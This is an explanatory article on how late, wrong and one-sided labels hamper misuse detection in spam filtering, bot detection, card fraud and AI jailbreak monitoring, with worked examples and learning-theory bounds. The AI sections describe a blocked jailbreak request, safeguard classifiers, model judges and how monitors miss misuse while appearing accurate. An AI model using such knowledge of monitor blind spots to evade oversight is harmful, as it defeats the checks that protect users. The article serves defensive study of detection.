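# Label asymmetry between attackers and defenders in misuse detection

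## What do attackers and defenders each learn from an attempt, and when?

Label asymmetry is an information gap between people who misuse an online service and the people who try to stop them. Someone who sends spam or pays with a stolen card usually finds out within seconds or minutes whether the attempt got through. The company running the service may wait weeks to find out whether the message or payment was misuse, and in many cases it never does. The gap matters because large services rely on detectors, programs that engineers train on past cases. Training works only if someone has correctly labeled those cases as misuse or legitimate.

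A similar problem arises in four domains. The oldest is email spam, unwanted bulk mail that often carries scams or malware. Mail providers filter out most of it before delivery. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million messages a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Recipients can report the spam that gets through, and the provider learns from their reports. By late 2024, a language model at Google was reviewing 1,000 times as many user-reported messages a day as before, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024).

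Bots are software-run accounts that pose as people. Their owners use them to inflate follower counts, run scams and spread propaganda. Most platforms verify new users by texting a code to a phone number, and a grey market sells ready-made verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price at $0.08 for Meta and $0.12 for Amazon. Facebook removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026).

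The most common form of online payment fraud is buying things with stolen card details. It involves the card's owner, the bank that issued the card, the shop, and often a payment company such as Stripe, which handles the shop's transactions and scores each payment for risk.

The newest domain is the jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Developers run classifiers that check the conversation and can stop the answer. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports one such block. The user had asked for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity.

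### One stolen card

A thief who buys a list of stolen card numbers does not know which of them still work. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* describes how thieves usually find out. A script tries each number with a tiny payment, or saves the card to a new customer account, and collects the bank's responses. Suppose that on 1 March the script charges one dollar to one of the cards. Stripe's detector scores a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*. It lets this one through, the bank approves it, and the thief learns that the card works.

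The detector's decision on an attempt (allow, block or flag) is the verdict. On 4 March the thief spends $400 at a different shop, and the verdict is again "allow". The gap between the test and this purchase is realistic. Visa (2025), in a brochure for its own detection product, says that among tested accounts that later suffered fraud, a third did so within five days of the approved test. When the goods arrive, the thief learns the outcome, meaning what the attempt finally achieved. The outcome can differ from the verdict if, for example, the shop grows suspicious and cancels the order before shipping, so that the thief gets an "allow" but no goods.

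The card's owner reads the monthly statement on 20 March, does not recognise the $400 payment and calls the bank. The call gives the defenders their first label, a record that a past case was misuse or legitimate, but this label is still provisional. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, owners typically have 120 days from the payment to complain, the shop then has 7 to 21 days to answer, and the bank usually takes another 60 to 75 days to decide. If the shop answers after 14 days and the bank takes 65, the decision comes on 7 June, 95 days after the purchase. The time between a verdict and a trustworthy label is called the verification delay. If the shop accepts the complaint instead, the case closes much sooner, but the shop loses the money.

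Even the bank's decision is a label that can differ from the ground truth, which is whether the owner authorised the payment. The owner may have forgotten the purchase or may be lying, and a shop that doesn't respond will probably lose whether or not the complaint was honest.

The one-dollar charge may never get a correct label. Testers choose small sums because owners are less likely to notice and report them, and the checks made when a card is saved do not normally appear on a statement. Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?* points out that the larger theft often happens at another shop. The first shop may therefore have no reason to review the charge, and its records will still list the customer as legitimate.

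### Counting mistakes

A false positive is a legitimate case that a detector blocks or flags, and a false negative is a case of misuse that it allows. The harm each error does differs between domains. For email, Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* argued that wrongly filtering a real message is usually far worse than letting spam in, because one lost message can make a user distrust the filter altogether.

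How often each mistake occurs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are misuse. Stripe puts fraud at roughly 1 in 1,000 payments and says that its detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 are fraudulent, and the detector wrongly blocks about 999 of the other 999,000. Suppose it also catches 800 of the frauds (an invented figure). Its recall, the share of misuse that it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are misuse, is 800 out of 1,799, or about 44%. Even perfect recall would raise precision only to about 50%, because the detector would still block about as many legitimate payments as fraudulent ones.

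Bots are much more common. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in late 2025, which makes high precision easier to reach. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for enforcement across all kinds of forbidden content on Facebook, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake.

All of these quantities are defined in terms of ground truth, but a defender can compute them only from labels. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude rates the safety of each conversation it has just had. The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is recall measured against the stronger classifier's labels, so it does not account for misuse that both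 miss.

Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a detector that reads a language model's internal activity for signs of hacking. In conversations that contained some harm, it flagged 21% of the passages labelled benign, against 0.8% in wholly benign conversations. When the researchers read the flagged passages, many appeared harmful, but they remain errors in the published scores.

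### Four separate differences

Attackers and defenders can differ in how soon they learn from an attempt, how reliable their information is, how many cases it covers, and what resources it takes to get. Discussions of label asymmetry often treat these four differences as one, but a side can be ahead on one and behind on another.

The most visible difference is how quickly each side learns the result. The thief in the example got the first verdict in less than a second, while the shop got the first complaint after 16 days. Payment fraud at least has a victim with a reason to complain. After a successful jailbreak, often the only person who sees the answer is the one who wanted it, so the developer has to find the case without a complaint. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which simulates attacks on AI services, assumes that an analyst typically needs 14 to 90 days to confirm what happened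 in a session.

Reliability is less one-sided, because both attackers and defenders get ambiguous results. An approved charge is good evidence that a stolen card works, but a refusal may mean that the detector caught the thief, that the owner had already cancelled the card, or that the account was empty. Someone who jailbreaks a model can see that it answered but may not know whether the answer is correct. For defenders, the ambiguity can lie in how to label an attempt. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) starts from human labels of "failed", "partially successful" and "successful", and counts partial successes as successes in its two-way comparison. A different choice would change the scores computed from the same conversations.

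Attackers get feedback on nearly all of their own attempts but none on other attackers' attempts. Defenders see all the traffic but have labels for little of it, and the labelled part is not a representative sample. For example, a blocked payment does not appear on the account owner's statement, so the owner cannot confirm or deny it. Labels that arrive only for cases given one of the two verdicts are called one-sided feedback. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this problem separately from label delay. The distinction matters because waiting does not remove the bias from one-sided feedback, whereas late labels eventually give a correct, if dated, picture as long as the delay is unrelated to both the verdict and the label.

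User reports can contribute little to detecting bots. Meta says it acted on 99.9% of the fake accounts it removed in late 2025 before anyone reported them. Its published figures exclude the millions of attempts to open an account that it blocks each day, according to the fake-accounts page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. AI developers also lack some data because they have agreements with some business customers under which they do not retain those customers' conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, in public testing since November 2026, for detecting misuse spread over many requests covered by such agreements while the data stays with the customer.

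Attackers also tend to spend less time and money on feedback than defenders do, though they seldom get it for nothing. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. Some platforms ban the internet address behind a failed registration. Defenders get labels by using investigators' time or by suffering losses. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the delay in confirming card fraud to a shortage of people to check the alerts.

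| Domain | How soon | How reliable | How many cases | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Sender: minutes, by mailing an account of their own. Provider: when a recipient reports it, if ever | Sender: good for that mailbox, weaker for others. Provider: recipients disagree on what is spam | Sender: own test messages. Provider: mostly delivered mail that someone reports | Sender: a few mailboxes. Provider: reports are free, review is not |
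| Automated accounts | Operator: at sign-up, or when the account stops working. Platform: minutes to never | Operator: a ban is clear, its cause is not. Platform: some real people behave like bots | Operator: own accounts. Platform: few user reports | Operator: cents per verification, plus lost accounts. Platform: investigation |
| Payment fraud | Thief: seconds. Shop and bank: days to months | Thief: approval is clear, refusal is not. Shop and bank: some complaints are mistaken or false | Thief: every card tried. Shop and bank: completed payments that owners notice | Thief: a stolen number. Shop and bank: lost goods, fees, staff |
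| Jailbreaks | User: seconds. Developer: after review, if ever | User: sees the answer, may misjudge it. Developer: sees the text, must guess the purpose | User: own attempts. Developer: conversations that a classifier or reviewer picks out | User: an account and some time. Developer: expert reviewers |

### The four-phase cycle

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla model how attackers and defenders use their information. They divide the contest into four repeating phases.

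1. Attack: the campaign is running and nobody on the defending side has noticed it.
2. Detect: the defender has noticed and is preparing a response, for instance by training a new model. The campaign is still working.
3. Defence: the response is in place and the campaign no longer works, but the attacker has yet to find this out.
4. Mutate: the attacker knows, and is changing the method. When the new version goes out, the cycle returns to the first phase.

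The attacker controls the first two phases and the defender the last two. A side controls a phase when the outcome favors it. Despite the names, the attacker therefore controls "detect", when messages still reach their victims, and the defender controls "mutate", when they do not. Each side wants to lengthen the phases it controls and shorten the others.

In this scheme, late labels lengthen "attack" and "detect", because the defender needs evidence first to notice a campaign and then to train against it. "Defence" lasts only until the attacker notices the block, so a quick verdict to the attacker shortens it. Suppose attack lasts 8 hours, detect 2, defence 2 and mutate 8. The campaign then works for 10 hours out of every 20. If the defender could hide the block for another 20 hours, the campaign would work for 10 hours out of every 40 with the same detector.

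Facebook let suspected phishing accounts, which send messages luring people to a fake login page, keep seeing their own messages while hiding them from the intended victims. To lengthen the "mutate" phase, in which attackers change their methods, the engineers favoured signals that are expensive to change. Earlier phishers had used predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered those, they disguised the text with punctuation and images. Facebook then added user reports and features of the sender's internet address, which forced the attackers to rent networks of hijacked computers to change addresses in bulk, and this costs far more than rewording a message.

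The paper follows one phishing campaign hour by hour. It began with a small set of hijacked accounts, which sent their contacts links to a fake page. Some recipients typed in their passwords, the attacker took over their accounts, and within a couple of hours the campaign was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and responded at once, then improved the response so that the accounts were returned to their owners. The number of messages fell as the attacker ran out of accounts. In a campaign that grows like this, the last hour before detection does far more harm than the first, so counting the hours understates the harm from delay.

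For this reason, Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than precision and recall. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. They write as practitioners and work through a single timeline, without measuring how long the four phases usually last. They also say the defender has two advantages, user feedback and a view of the whole network. In *Protecting the Graph*, a talk from the same spring, Stein (2011) lists the attackers' assets as far more labour, networks of hijacked machines, and stocks of fake and stolen accounts.

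Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, makes a stronger claim about attackers. He calls the wait for fraud labels a "blind period" and says that fraudsters actively exploit it by changing their methods while keeping their payments statistically ordinary. His experiments simulate these changes in past transactions, without a live opponent, so the exploitation is a premise of the study, not a finding. In its general form, the claim is that attackers learn verdicts sooner and with more certainty than defenders learn ground truth, so they can adapt faster than detectors and hold a lasting advantage.

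## How late, incomplete and wrong are defenders' labels?

Whether attackers hold a lasting advantage depends partly on how poorly informed defenders are, which varies a good deal across the four domains. Card fraud has the best figures, because victims lose money and banks record the dates.

### Card fraud

Nguyen and colleagues used a live fraud detection system to measure the delay between the first fraudulent payment on a card and the blocking of that card. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour, and 30% were blocked within a day. Most were blocked within seven to ten days, which is the verification delay that most other studies of card fraud assume.

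The system they describe works in two stages. The first detector accepts or refuses each payment while the customer waits. It favours precision over recall, because refusing an honest customer is costly, so it lets much of the fraud through. A second, more thorough detector then examines completed payments and sends alerts to human investigators. They may review the riskiest alerts after a few minutes and others after several days.

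A day after the first fraud, about 70% of the cards were still not blocked. About 70% also had at least three more payments by then, made by the thief or the owner, so at least 40% must be in both groups. Thieves tend to use a card several times in quick succession, so for many of these cards a day's delay means several losses.

These figures probably understate the delay, since a card that nobody blocked has no delay to measure. Some frauds raise no alert and come to light only when the cardholder reports them, sometimes weeks later. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, draw on earlier research to describe a similar split across online commerce. Investigations can take minutes to days, while outside notices, such as those from the card's issuing bank, take days to weeks. Investigators also miss some fraud because they lack time or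 the thief has hidden it well, so a payment they clear may still be fraudulent.

For Visa, the usual 120-day limit on complaints can also run from the expected delivery date, according to the *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* from Chargebacks911, a company that helps shops with disputes. Mastercard applies the same limit to most fraud claims but allows only 90 days for most claims about authorisation errors, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit*.

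Customers don't write in to confirm that a payment was genuine, so defenders must decide how long to wait without a fraud report before labelling it genuine. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for bank transfers. When a customer adds a new payee, a detector estimates the chance that someone will use that payee's account for fraud within 30 days. Most fraudulent payees are discovered within a few days, and on day 30 the bank automatically labels every payee not yet found to be fraudulent as genuine. The data contain about 540,000 new payees a month, of which roughly 540 (0.10%) are fraudulent.

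With monthly training, the labels for September are complete at the end of October and the new model is deployed in early November. A trick that thieves first used on 1 September can be two months old before the model learns from it. A shorter cut-off would reduce this delay, but more frauds would be labelled "genuine" because the victim had not yet noticed. Waiting the full 120 days allowed for a card dispute would avoid most of those errors, but the model's training data would be at least four months old.

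Recent data are also skewed towards fraud, because fraud labels arrive sooner than genuine ones. A week after the payees were added, nearly all the labels are "fraud", since no payee has reached day 30. An analyst who counts only labelled cases will greatly overestimate the fraud rate, and one who assumes that all unlabelled cases are genuine will underestimate it.

Cardholders' complaints can also be mistaken or dishonest. Visa lets shops contest fraud claims on online purchases with evidence linking the disputed payment to the customer's earlier dealings with the shop. Updated rules for this evidence took effect on 24 October 2026, according to RapidCents, a payments company. The evidence helps only with returning customers, because a first-time buyer who lies leaves much the same record as a real victim. Banks also often cannot tell whether a customer is lying or has forgotten the purchase,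 so it is hard to estimate how common dishonest claims are.

### The blind period

Payment companies commonly observe payments for 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model, according to Solozobov, who calls this wait the "blind period". Regulated firms then add their own checks before they release a new model. Six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

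During this time, defenders can still watch features of the payments, such as their amounts, countries and detector scores. Solozobov tested how much this reveals on about 590,000 card payments, using artificial changes to the data and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. His monitors detected every change that made the payments look different, but never a change that affected only which payments were fraudulent. No monitor could have detected that kind of change without labels, because nothing visible had changed.

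He also scored the available evidence with an index of how complete, fresh, reliable and representative it was. By day 60 the index was 0.418 when the fraud had not changed and 0.242 when it had changed invisibly. The exact numbers depend on how he built the index, but their order is informative because the evidence was worst when the monitors could not detect the change.

Another approach is to estimate the missing labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* uses the detector's own score to count each case that is still unlabelled, so a payment with a 30% chance of fraud counts as 0.3 of a fraud. This corrected the estimate of recall on some real datasets but only partly corrected the estimate of precision. The method also requires scores that match real frequencies. They no longer match when the detector rates a new kind of fraud as safe, and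 Solozobov notes that a similar open-source method then usually overestimates the detector's performance.

### Spam

Spam filters get many more labels, but a spam report only shows that one person did not want a message. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann (2008) measured how often recipients disagree. They used data from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, which polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day. Each volunteer labelled at most one randomly chosen message a day from their own mail, including messages bound for the junk folder. In April and May 2007 this produced 2.67 million labels, 58% of them "spam".

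The researchers then grouped messages with nearly identical text to compare the labels that different people gave to the same mailing. About 32% of all messages fell into groups of five or more. Groups in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were "spam" held 8.1% of all messages. Counting every group with any disagreement raises the share to 21.2%, though some of those disagreements may be accidental. The real share could be higher still, because the method misses small mailings.

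Such messages are called gray mail, and most of the disagreement about them is sincere. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) cites an estimate that two-thirds of users want unsolicited advertising from firms they have already dealt with, while one-third call it spam. People who tire of a newsletter often report it as spam instead of unsubscribing, and some companies ignore requests to unsubscribe. In all these cases the label depends on the recipient as well as the message, so there is no single ground truth for everyone.

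This limits any filter that treats all users alike. Chang and colleagues imagined an ideal filter that gives every message in a group the label that most recipients chose. That filter would still have contradicted the recipient's own label on 41,068 messages, or 1.54% of the total. Yih and colleagues tried to find the disputed messages by looking for those on which a filter was unsure, but this worked poorly. They suspect that uncertain scores may instead indicate ordinary spam that has partly evaded the filter.

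People also mislabel messages by mistake. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) puts the error rate at 3% to 7% when people deliberately sort messages. Labels from a "report spam" button may be worse, because the provider assumes that every unreported message is legitimate, including those the recipient deleted or never opened. *Shades of Gray* cites a 2010 industry survey in which 57% of the people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose, because they could not tell whether it was spam.

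One of the datasets that Cormack and Kołcz used contains emails from the energy company Enron that became public during a criminal investigation. Experts had labelled them carefully, and volunteers on the web later labelled them again. The paper's counts cover 80,476 messages. Two volunteers who saw the same message disagreed about 10% of the time. Compared with the experts' labels, the volunteers called 10.5% of the legitimate messages spam and 4.2% of the spam legitimate. They may have been so suspicious because they were reading other people's mail. An employee would recognise a colleague's name or an expected report in a message that looks odd to a stranger.

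The best filters did better than these volunteers, with an error rate of about 0.5% on accurately labelled mail. A filter that is more accurate than the labels is hard to measure. Suppose that 6% of the labels are wrong and a filter errs on 0.5% of messages. If its mistakes all fall on correctly labelled messages, its apparent error is 6.5%. If they all fall on mislabelled messages, the filter agrees with those wrong labels and its apparent error is 5.5%. A filter with twice as many mistakes could have an apparent error anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter might appear more accurate.

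### False reports by attackers

Spammers can also corrupt the labels on purpose. Web mail services let users mark a message in the junk folder as "not spam", and a filter that trusts these votes will let similar mail through. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large provider. They found that spammers used hijacked accounts both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam those accounts received. The votes kept the spammers' internet addresses in good standing, so the spammers could keep sending for longer. The researchers' method identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably hijacked, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

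In 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer and his companies, partly over "not spam" votes from what it said were phony Hotmail accounts, Virus Bulletin (2010) reported. An associate of the spammer argued that the messages could not be spam because so many users had moved them out of the junk folder. If Microsoft was right about the accounts, this defence relied on the same fake votes that had misled the filter.

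Gmail later faced the same tactic. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter with false "not spam" reports between late November 2017 and early 2018. He describes the senders as some of the most advanced spam groups. He also describes people doing the reverse, filing false complaints against legitimate content to hurt a competitor or take revenge. He advises platforms to limit how much any one user can contribute to the training data and never to impose a penalty based on complaints alone.

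False reports differ from honest mistakes because attackers choose where to place them. A careless user mislabels messages more or less at random, and other users' correct labels can outnumber the errors. A spammer with thousands of accounts can concentrate false labels on one mailing, where honest reports may still be few.

### Bots

Bots rarely have a victim who would report them. People who buy followers get what they paid for, and people who see the inflated count don't know it is inflated. Scam bots do have victims, but they report the scam, often without knowing whether a person or a program ran the account. Meta reports that it found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on before any user reported them, but this figure doesn't measure how many fake accounts it missed, because it only counts those Meta acted on.

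Without complaints, platforms depend on people to judge accounts. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, tested how well this works by asking crowd workers to classify Twitter accounts whose nature the researchers already knew. The workers recognised more than 90% of the genuine accounts and of the older, cruder spambots, but fewer than a quarter of a newer kind of bot that had a plausible profile and mixed everyday posts with promotional ones. The researchers knew about these bots from campaigns in which many accounts acted together, such as one that retweeted a candidate in an Italian city election, and a person who looks at a single account cannot see that pattern.

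Labellers can agree on bots like these and still be wrong, though platforms often ask several people to label the same account and treat agreement as a sign of quality. Suppose that each labeller has a one in four chance of recognising a bot, independently of the others. Two labellers will then agree on 62.5% of bots, and both will be wrong in 90% of those cases. A majority vote among more labellers would make the result worse, because most of them would make the same mistake.

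When a platform removes a real person's account by mistake, that person has a reason to appeal, and the appeal can give the platform a label. But bot owners can appeal too, and many real people open a new account instead.

### AI misuse

An AI developer usually has the full text of a request but may still be unable to tell whether it was misuse. Many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same answer serves legitimate and harmful purposes. A request to find weaknesses in a company's login page may come from a tester the company hired or from a thief. The request about the chikungunya virus that Anthropic blocked was presented as help with a grant application, which a real researcher would also ask for. More time does not settle such cases, because the label depends on the user's purpose, which the user may never reveal.

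Misuse is also very rare compared with ordinary use, so almost all of even a careful reviewer's "misuse" labels can be false. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is misuse and a reviewer mislabels 3% of conversations, the lower end of Cormack and Kołcz's range for spam. If the reviewer reads 10,000 random conversations, they will probably find the one real case and wrongly label about 300 innocent ones as misuse.

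Developers therefore use automated checks to choose what to examine more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two checks for biological threats. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines which category of threat, if any, the answer falls into. This saves a lot of work, but a conversation that the classifier doesn't flag never reaches the reasoning model.

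Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its safeguards refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Even at that low rate, most of the refusals could be mistakes. If ten exchanges in a million were real misuse (an invented figure) and the safeguards caught all ten, 490 of the 500 refusals would be false positives, and precision would be 2%. Someone would have to separate the ten from the 490 before the refusals could serve as labels.

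Experts do not always agree when they do this kind of sorting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on a related problem, the handling of users in a mental health crisis. Clinicians who scored the same answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether an answer was desirable rather than whether a user meant harm. They could read the whole exchange and did not have to guess at a hidden purpose, so agreement on misuse may well be lower.

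Developers also use models as judges, which are cheap enough to run on far more text than people can read. But when developers check one automated judge against another, as Zhang and colleagues did, both can share a weakness and wrongly label the same jailbreak harmless, just as two labellers can both mistake a well-made bot for a person.

### Two opposite forms of one-sided feedback

In fraud and spam detection, complaints label the cases the detector let through, but blocked cases stay unlabelled. Cardholders report fraudulent payments, and users report spam that reaches their inbox. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) gives the example of users who never open the junk folder, so the provider never learns about the legitimate mail in it. Tax and colleagues point out that when a payment is blocked automatically, the shop suspects fraud but has no evidence. Lenders face the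 same problem because they only find out whether the applicants they accept repay.

False positives stay hidden here. In the previous section's payment example, the detector blocked 800 of the 1,000 frauds in a million payments, along with 999 legitimate payments. The owners' complaints eventually reveal the 200 frauds that got through. If the shop assumes that all 1,799 blocked payments were fraud, it will count 1,999 frauds and conclude that it caught 90% of them. The true figure is 80%. The shop overestimates precision by much more, because it believes that every block was correct when only 44% were. A new model trained on these records would also learn to block the same honest customers.

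Defenders do get some labels for blocked cases. A customer may phone to ask why a payment failed, and a careful user may move a message out of the junk folder. But moving the message counts as the same "not spam" vote that spammers learned to forge. Spam filters thus have few labels for blocked mail, and attackers have a strong reason to corrupt those few. Even Hotmail's random survey missed mail from senders on a blocklist, which was deleted before it could reach the volunteers. A shop or mail provider can let a small share of blocked cases through to learn what they were, but this allows some extra fraud or spam.

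AI misuse has the opposite problem. When a monitor flags a conversation, a reviewer can read and label it, even if the safeguards blocked the answer. When the monitor misses one, the user got what they wanted and has no reason to report it. Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, which means moving criminal money to hide where it came from. The customer is the offender or an accomplice, so nobody complains about a transfer that the monitoring system missed. Bank staff examine the flagged transfers, and the bank records the rest as ordinary business.

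The hidden error here is the false negative. Suppose that 900 conversations are misuse and the monitor flags 270 of them. It misses 630, of which 30 later come to light, perhaps through a police inquiry or a journalist. The developer now knows of 300 cases, and its monitor flagged 270 of them, so recall appears to be 90%. That figure leaves out the 600 cases the developer doesn't know about, and true recall is 270 out of 900, or 30%.

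The size of the error depends on how many missed cases surface. If r is the true recall and d is the share of missed cases that the developer later discovers, then

apparent recall = r / (r + d(1 − r)).

In the example, r is 0.3 and d is 30/630, or about 0.048. The apparent figure would be correct if d were 1, but if d were 0 the monitor would seem to catch everything, however little it caught.

A developer that looks harder for missed cases can therefore appear to have a worse monitor. If investigators in the example found 180 of the missed cases instead of 30, apparent recall would fall from 90% to 60%, although the monitor had not changed. Apparent recall can also understate a real decline. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak and the monitor now flags only 90 of the 900 cases. If the same small share of missed cases came to light (about 39 of 810), apparent recall would fall only from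 90% to 70%, although the monitor would be catching two-thirds fewer cases than before.

Many defenders face both forms at once. At an online shop, complaints provide labels for some of the payments that went through, investigators label some of the suspicious ones, and automatically blocked payments get no label. In the resulting training data, a "legitimate" label may mean that an investigator checked the payment, or only that nobody complained in time. Unless the company records which, a model will treat both as equally certain.

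## How much do bad labels slow a detector's learning?

Late, wrong and missing labels harm a detector in different ways, and learning theory has a formula for each. Most of these formulas are worst-case guarantees, so they are better for showing how the harm grows as labels get worse than for predicting what a particular company will lose.

Regret is a common measure of how well a detector learns. Suppose a detector judges T cases one after another. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best single rule, chosen in hindsight from a fixed set, would have made. If the detector makes 3,000 mistakes on a million payments and the best rule would have made 2,000, the regret is 1,000. Good learning methods typically guarantee a regret of around √T, ignoring constants. That is 1,000 extra mistakes in a million cases but only 10,000 in 100 million, so the detector's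 error rate gradually approaches the best rule's.

### Late labels

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of delayed labels on regret depends on where the cases come from. If the cases are random and their mix never changes, an old label is as informative as a new one, so a delay only postpones the learning and adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret. For example, a delay of 30 rounds (a round is one decision) might raise a regret of 1,000 to 1,030.

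If an opponent chooses the cases, the delay multiplies the regret bound instead. Let f(T) be the bound with immediate labels and τ the delay in rounds. The bound becomes

(τ + 1) · f(T / (τ + 1)).

When f(T) is √T, the bound equals √(τ + 1) · √T. A delay of 30 rounds therefore multiplies the bound by √31, or about 5.6, so a bound of 1,000 becomes about 5,600.

The formula comes from running 31 copies of the detector in rotation. The first copy judges cases 1, 32, 63 and so on. By each copy's next turn, the label for its previous case has arrived. But each copy learns from only one case in 31, and all 31 must learn the same things separately. When the delay is fixed and every case eventually gets a label, no method can guarantee much better, because the opponent can use one kind of attack for 31 rounds and switch just as the first label for it arrives. Joulani and colleagues extended the method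 to varying delays and partial feedback, but they could not prove that the multiplication is unavoidable when feedback is partial.

The multiplier also depends on what counts as a round. Suppose a shop handles 1,000 payments a day for 1,000 days and each label takes 30 days to arrive. If a round is one payment, the delay is 30,000 rounds and the bound is about 173 times what it would be with instant labels. If a round is a day's payments, the multiplier is only 5.6, but the starting bound is higher because the detector learns just once a day. Both calculations give a regret bound of about 175,000.

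Card fraud violates two assumptions behind these results. The adversarial bound requires the delay to be independent of the detector's verdict, but blocked payments may never get a label. The result for random cases also requires the delay to be independent of the ground truth, but fraud labels arrive sooner than labels for genuine payments. The mild, additive penalty may therefore be an underestimate for card fraud, even if thieves never changed their methods.

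More recent theory gives a smaller regret bound for defenders with occasional backlogs. The bound of Joulani and colleagues depends on the largest number of labels outstanding at any one time. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose regret is of order √(T + D), where T is the number of rounds and D is the sum of all the delays. This is the best possible rate against an arbitrary opponent. Suppose a shop normally gets its labels immediately, but none arrive during one stretch of 10,000 payments, and then they all come together. Over a million payments, the older bound rises from 1,000 to about 100,000, while √(T + D) is only about 7,100.

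Esposito and colleagues study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players use their method, regret stops growing with T and depends only on the largest number of outstanding labels. But when the players have different delays, this result requires them to tell each other which feedback has arrived, and a spammer has no reason to help a mail provider do this. Without such cooperation, each player's guarantee depends on that player's own delays. A defender's worst-case bound is therefore the same whether the attacker learns the verdict in a second or a month, because it already allows for the most damaging sequence of attacks. The bound measures the effect of late labels but doesn't show how much being slower than the attacker matters.

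### Wrong labels

The standard result on wrong labels comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which notes that Shackelford and Volper discovered it independently. The paper's example is a customs officer learning to recognise smugglers by their appearance. During training, the officer searches every traveller, but sometimes misses a smuggler's goods or catches an innocent traveller whose bag someone else has used. Each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others, and η is below one half.

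Errors of this kind make good and bad rules harder to tell apart. If a share η of labels is wrong, a rule that is wrong on a share r of cases disagrees with a share η + r(1 − 2η) of the labels. When 30% of labels are wrong, for example, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases disagrees with 34%. The gap between the two rules is 4 percentage points, compared with 10 if all the labels were correct. When 40% of labels are wrong, the gap is 2 points.

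The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the need grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 6.25 times as many examples at 30% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full bound. To choose among N rules and end up, with probability at least 1 − δ, with one whose error rate is below ε, it is enough to have

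2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. For 1,000 rules, an error rate below 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 8,500 examples when noise is close to zero, 53,000 at 30% and 212,000 at 40%. Later work reduced the dependence on ε, but the noise factor remains. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, for rich enough sets of rules, even a learner using a quantum computer cannot avoid it.

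At the error rates that Cormack and Kołcz give for people who deliberately sort their mail, 3% to 7%, a filter needs only 13% to 35% more examples. A provider with millions of spam reports can easily supply them. Paying several people to label each message and taking the majority vote doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), the number of votes needed per message grows by the same factor, so the total is slightly higher than with single labels on more messages.

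Adding labels doesn't help a detector when half of them are wrong, and makes it worse when most are wrong. In the study by Cresci and colleagues, crowd workers mistook most of the newer spambots for people. A detector trained on more of their labels would only make the same mistake more consistently.

Deliberate label errors are sometimes no worse than accidental ones. Suppose an attacker can change labels only at random moments, and may choose not to. Diochnos shows that the detector then needs no more examples than it would with accidental errors, because every label the attacker leaves alone is evidence for the correct rule.

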